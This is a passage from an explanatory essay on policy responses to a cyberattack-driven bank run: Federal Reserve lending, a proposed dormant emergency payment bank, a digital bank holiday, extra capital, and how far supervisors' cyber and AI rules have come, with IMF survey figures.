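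But banks are often reluctant to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger mention the cost, the need for collateral and the stigma of borrowing, which others may take as a sign of weakness. American law also bars the Federal Reserve from giving emergency loans to an individual securities dealer, although the central bank can set up a program for many dealers in an industry-wide crisis. It may therefore have more trouble helping after an attack that affects only one dealer.

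The hardest case is a bank that can't send payments. Lending it more cash would achieve little, so the central bank can do more good by lending to the banks waiting to be paid, since they can still pledge collateral.

Something like this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some banks had technical trouble sending payments and built up more cash than they wanted, while others held on to their cash because they didn't know what payments they would receive. The Federal Reserve supplied large amounts of extra reserves, and the payment system recovered.

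Lending to healthy banks doesn't directly help the stricken bank's customers. A company whose payroll money is stuck there could ask another bank for a loan, but that bank would have to decide quickly whether to lend without being able to verify the deposit.

Once the attacked bank can make at least its largest payments, perhaps by telephone, it may also need to borrow. If it pledged collateral before the attack, the central bank already has a record of the pledged loans and their value. But that record doesn't show whether the bank is solvent, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Emergency Guarantee Authority*, the Federal Reserve can support only solvent banks as lender of last resort. A government guarantee could cover the central bank's risk, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the bank turned out to be insolvent.

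### An emergency bank for payments

Duffie and Younger also worry that customers could be afraid to send money through any large bank, even if all of them have enough cash. Companies could then move their deposits to money market funds that hold government debt. These funds are safe, but they aren't connected to the payment system and could not handle a country's payrolls and settlements at short notice.

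They propose an "emergency payment node", a bank that stays dormant until a crisis. Its only assets would be deposits at the Federal Reserve, so it would have no loans that could go bad. Selected banks, securities dealers and money market funds would have accounts there, normally with little or nothing in them. If a fund expected $500 million from a dealer the next day and feared that its usual bank would go offline, the dealer could pay the money into the fund's emergency account, and the fund could send it on from there.

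The emergency bank would be harder to attack than an ordinary one because it would have few users and almost no activity in normal times. But it would be costly to keep ready, and each drill could let malware in. It could also make a run worse by giving frightened depositors a safe place to move their money. To discourage this, Duffie and Younger would have the bank pay no interest, limit opening balances and close as soon as the crisis ended. The Federal Reserve could lend to banks that lost deposits in the meantime.

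A bigger limitation of the proposal is that the emergency bank can't release the fund's $500 million if it is already stuck at a stricken bank. The scheme would still be useful, because it would keep new payments moving when people are afraid their money will get stuck.

After the 2008 crisis, firms in the repo market considered a similar standby institution to back up a clearing bank, but never created it, possibly because it needed so much capital. The Federal Reserve could instead give money market funds temporary accounts, which would avoid creating a new bank but would presumably need a new law.

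Allen, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers a more drastic remedy, a "digital bank holiday", in which the government would temporarily close the banks, as President Roosevelt did in 1933. Allen sees this strictly as a last resort. It suits a cyber run especially badly because it would stop withdrawals by cutting off everyone's access to their money, which is what depositors feared. Depositors who expected a holiday would also have reason to withdraw sooner.

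### Capital against losses

Banks already hold capital against operational risk, and supervisors could require more. If the mid-sized bank had to raise another $2.2 billion from shareholders instead of lenders, it would pay about $110 million more a year, because shareholders expect a return five percentage points higher. The cost to society is probably lower, since more capital makes a bank safer and its investors should therefore accept a lower return.

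Extra capital would let the bank absorb an extreme loss and give depositors less reason to doubt it, but would not restore payments or damaged records. Large banks can already absorb the IMF's extreme loss, so spending the money on recovery would probably do more good.

In their October post on the latest GFSR, Vamvakidis and Wu recommend capital requirements for banks' exposures to AI companies, private credit and other nonbank finance. The requirements are meant to limit losses from a market fall. If they do, banks will also have more capital left when a cyber loss occurs.

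### Advice and binding rules

Most proposals published since May 2026 are advice. The table compares them with two older sets of rules that firms must follow.

| Source | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, from January 2025 | Operational resilience at financial firms | Law in the EU |
| SWIFT's security controls | Protection of payment messages | 25 of 32 are mandatory for users |
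| Adrian and colleagues, June 2026 | Seven actions, including supplier oversight and wider cyber exercises | Advice |
| Adrian, July 2026 | Maps of AI dependencies, standards for providers | Advice |
| FSB chair's letter, August 2026 | Safer release of AI models, better recovery | Request |
| Vamvakidis and Wu, October 2026 | Better incident reporting and resilience testing | Advice |

National supervisors can turn such advice into requirements. In September, *When machines attack* found that supervisors were mostly strengthening existing rules on cyber risk instead of writing new ones for AI, with more emphasis on fast patching and recovery. This seems sensible, since a bank needs the same backups whether a person or an AI model broke in, and new laws take years. But supervisors may ask for faster work without checking that banks have enough staff to do it.

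In his letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey asks governments to support the safe release and use of advanced AI models, as well as better recovery at banks and their suppliers, according to the board's press release (FSB, 2026). The request on AI is the one most directly aimed at attackers' tools, but it is also the one the letter's recipients are least able to carry out. Finance ministries and central banks seldom regulate AI developers, and Bailey warns that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of such models, Seers reports for Reuters.

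The FSB has also issued sound practices for financial firms that use AI, including two on cyber and supplier risks. The practices are not an international standard, and the FSB did not write them specifically for the most advanced models, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*.

Many countries started from a low base. In 2023 the IMF surveyed central banks and supervisors in 74 emerging and developing economies:

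| Measure in place | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Regular cyber tests and exercises required | 72% |
| Regime for reporting cyber incidents | 49% |
| Firms systematically share information on threats | 28% |
| Cyber risk included in stress tests | 27% |
| Map of links between firms and their technology | 8% |

So only about six of the 74 countries had the kind of map that Adrian recommended three years later. The average score on the IMF's preparedness index, which runs from 0 to 5, rose from 2.8 in 2021 to 3 in 2023, while more than one country in five scored below 2. At that pace, the average would be only about 3.3 by 2026. In January of that year, the IMF was still giving much the same advice in *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (2026), telling authorities to test firms systematically and oversee their suppliers.

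Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of these measures to introduce. It lets a supervisor who hears of the same flaw from two banks warn the others, and it would gradually supply the loss data that the IMF's estimates lack. The FSB published a common format for such reports in 2025 so that an international bank doesn't have to describe the same attack differently to each authority. But supervisors have to keep the reports confidential at first, because news of an attack could start a run before the bank knows what has happened.
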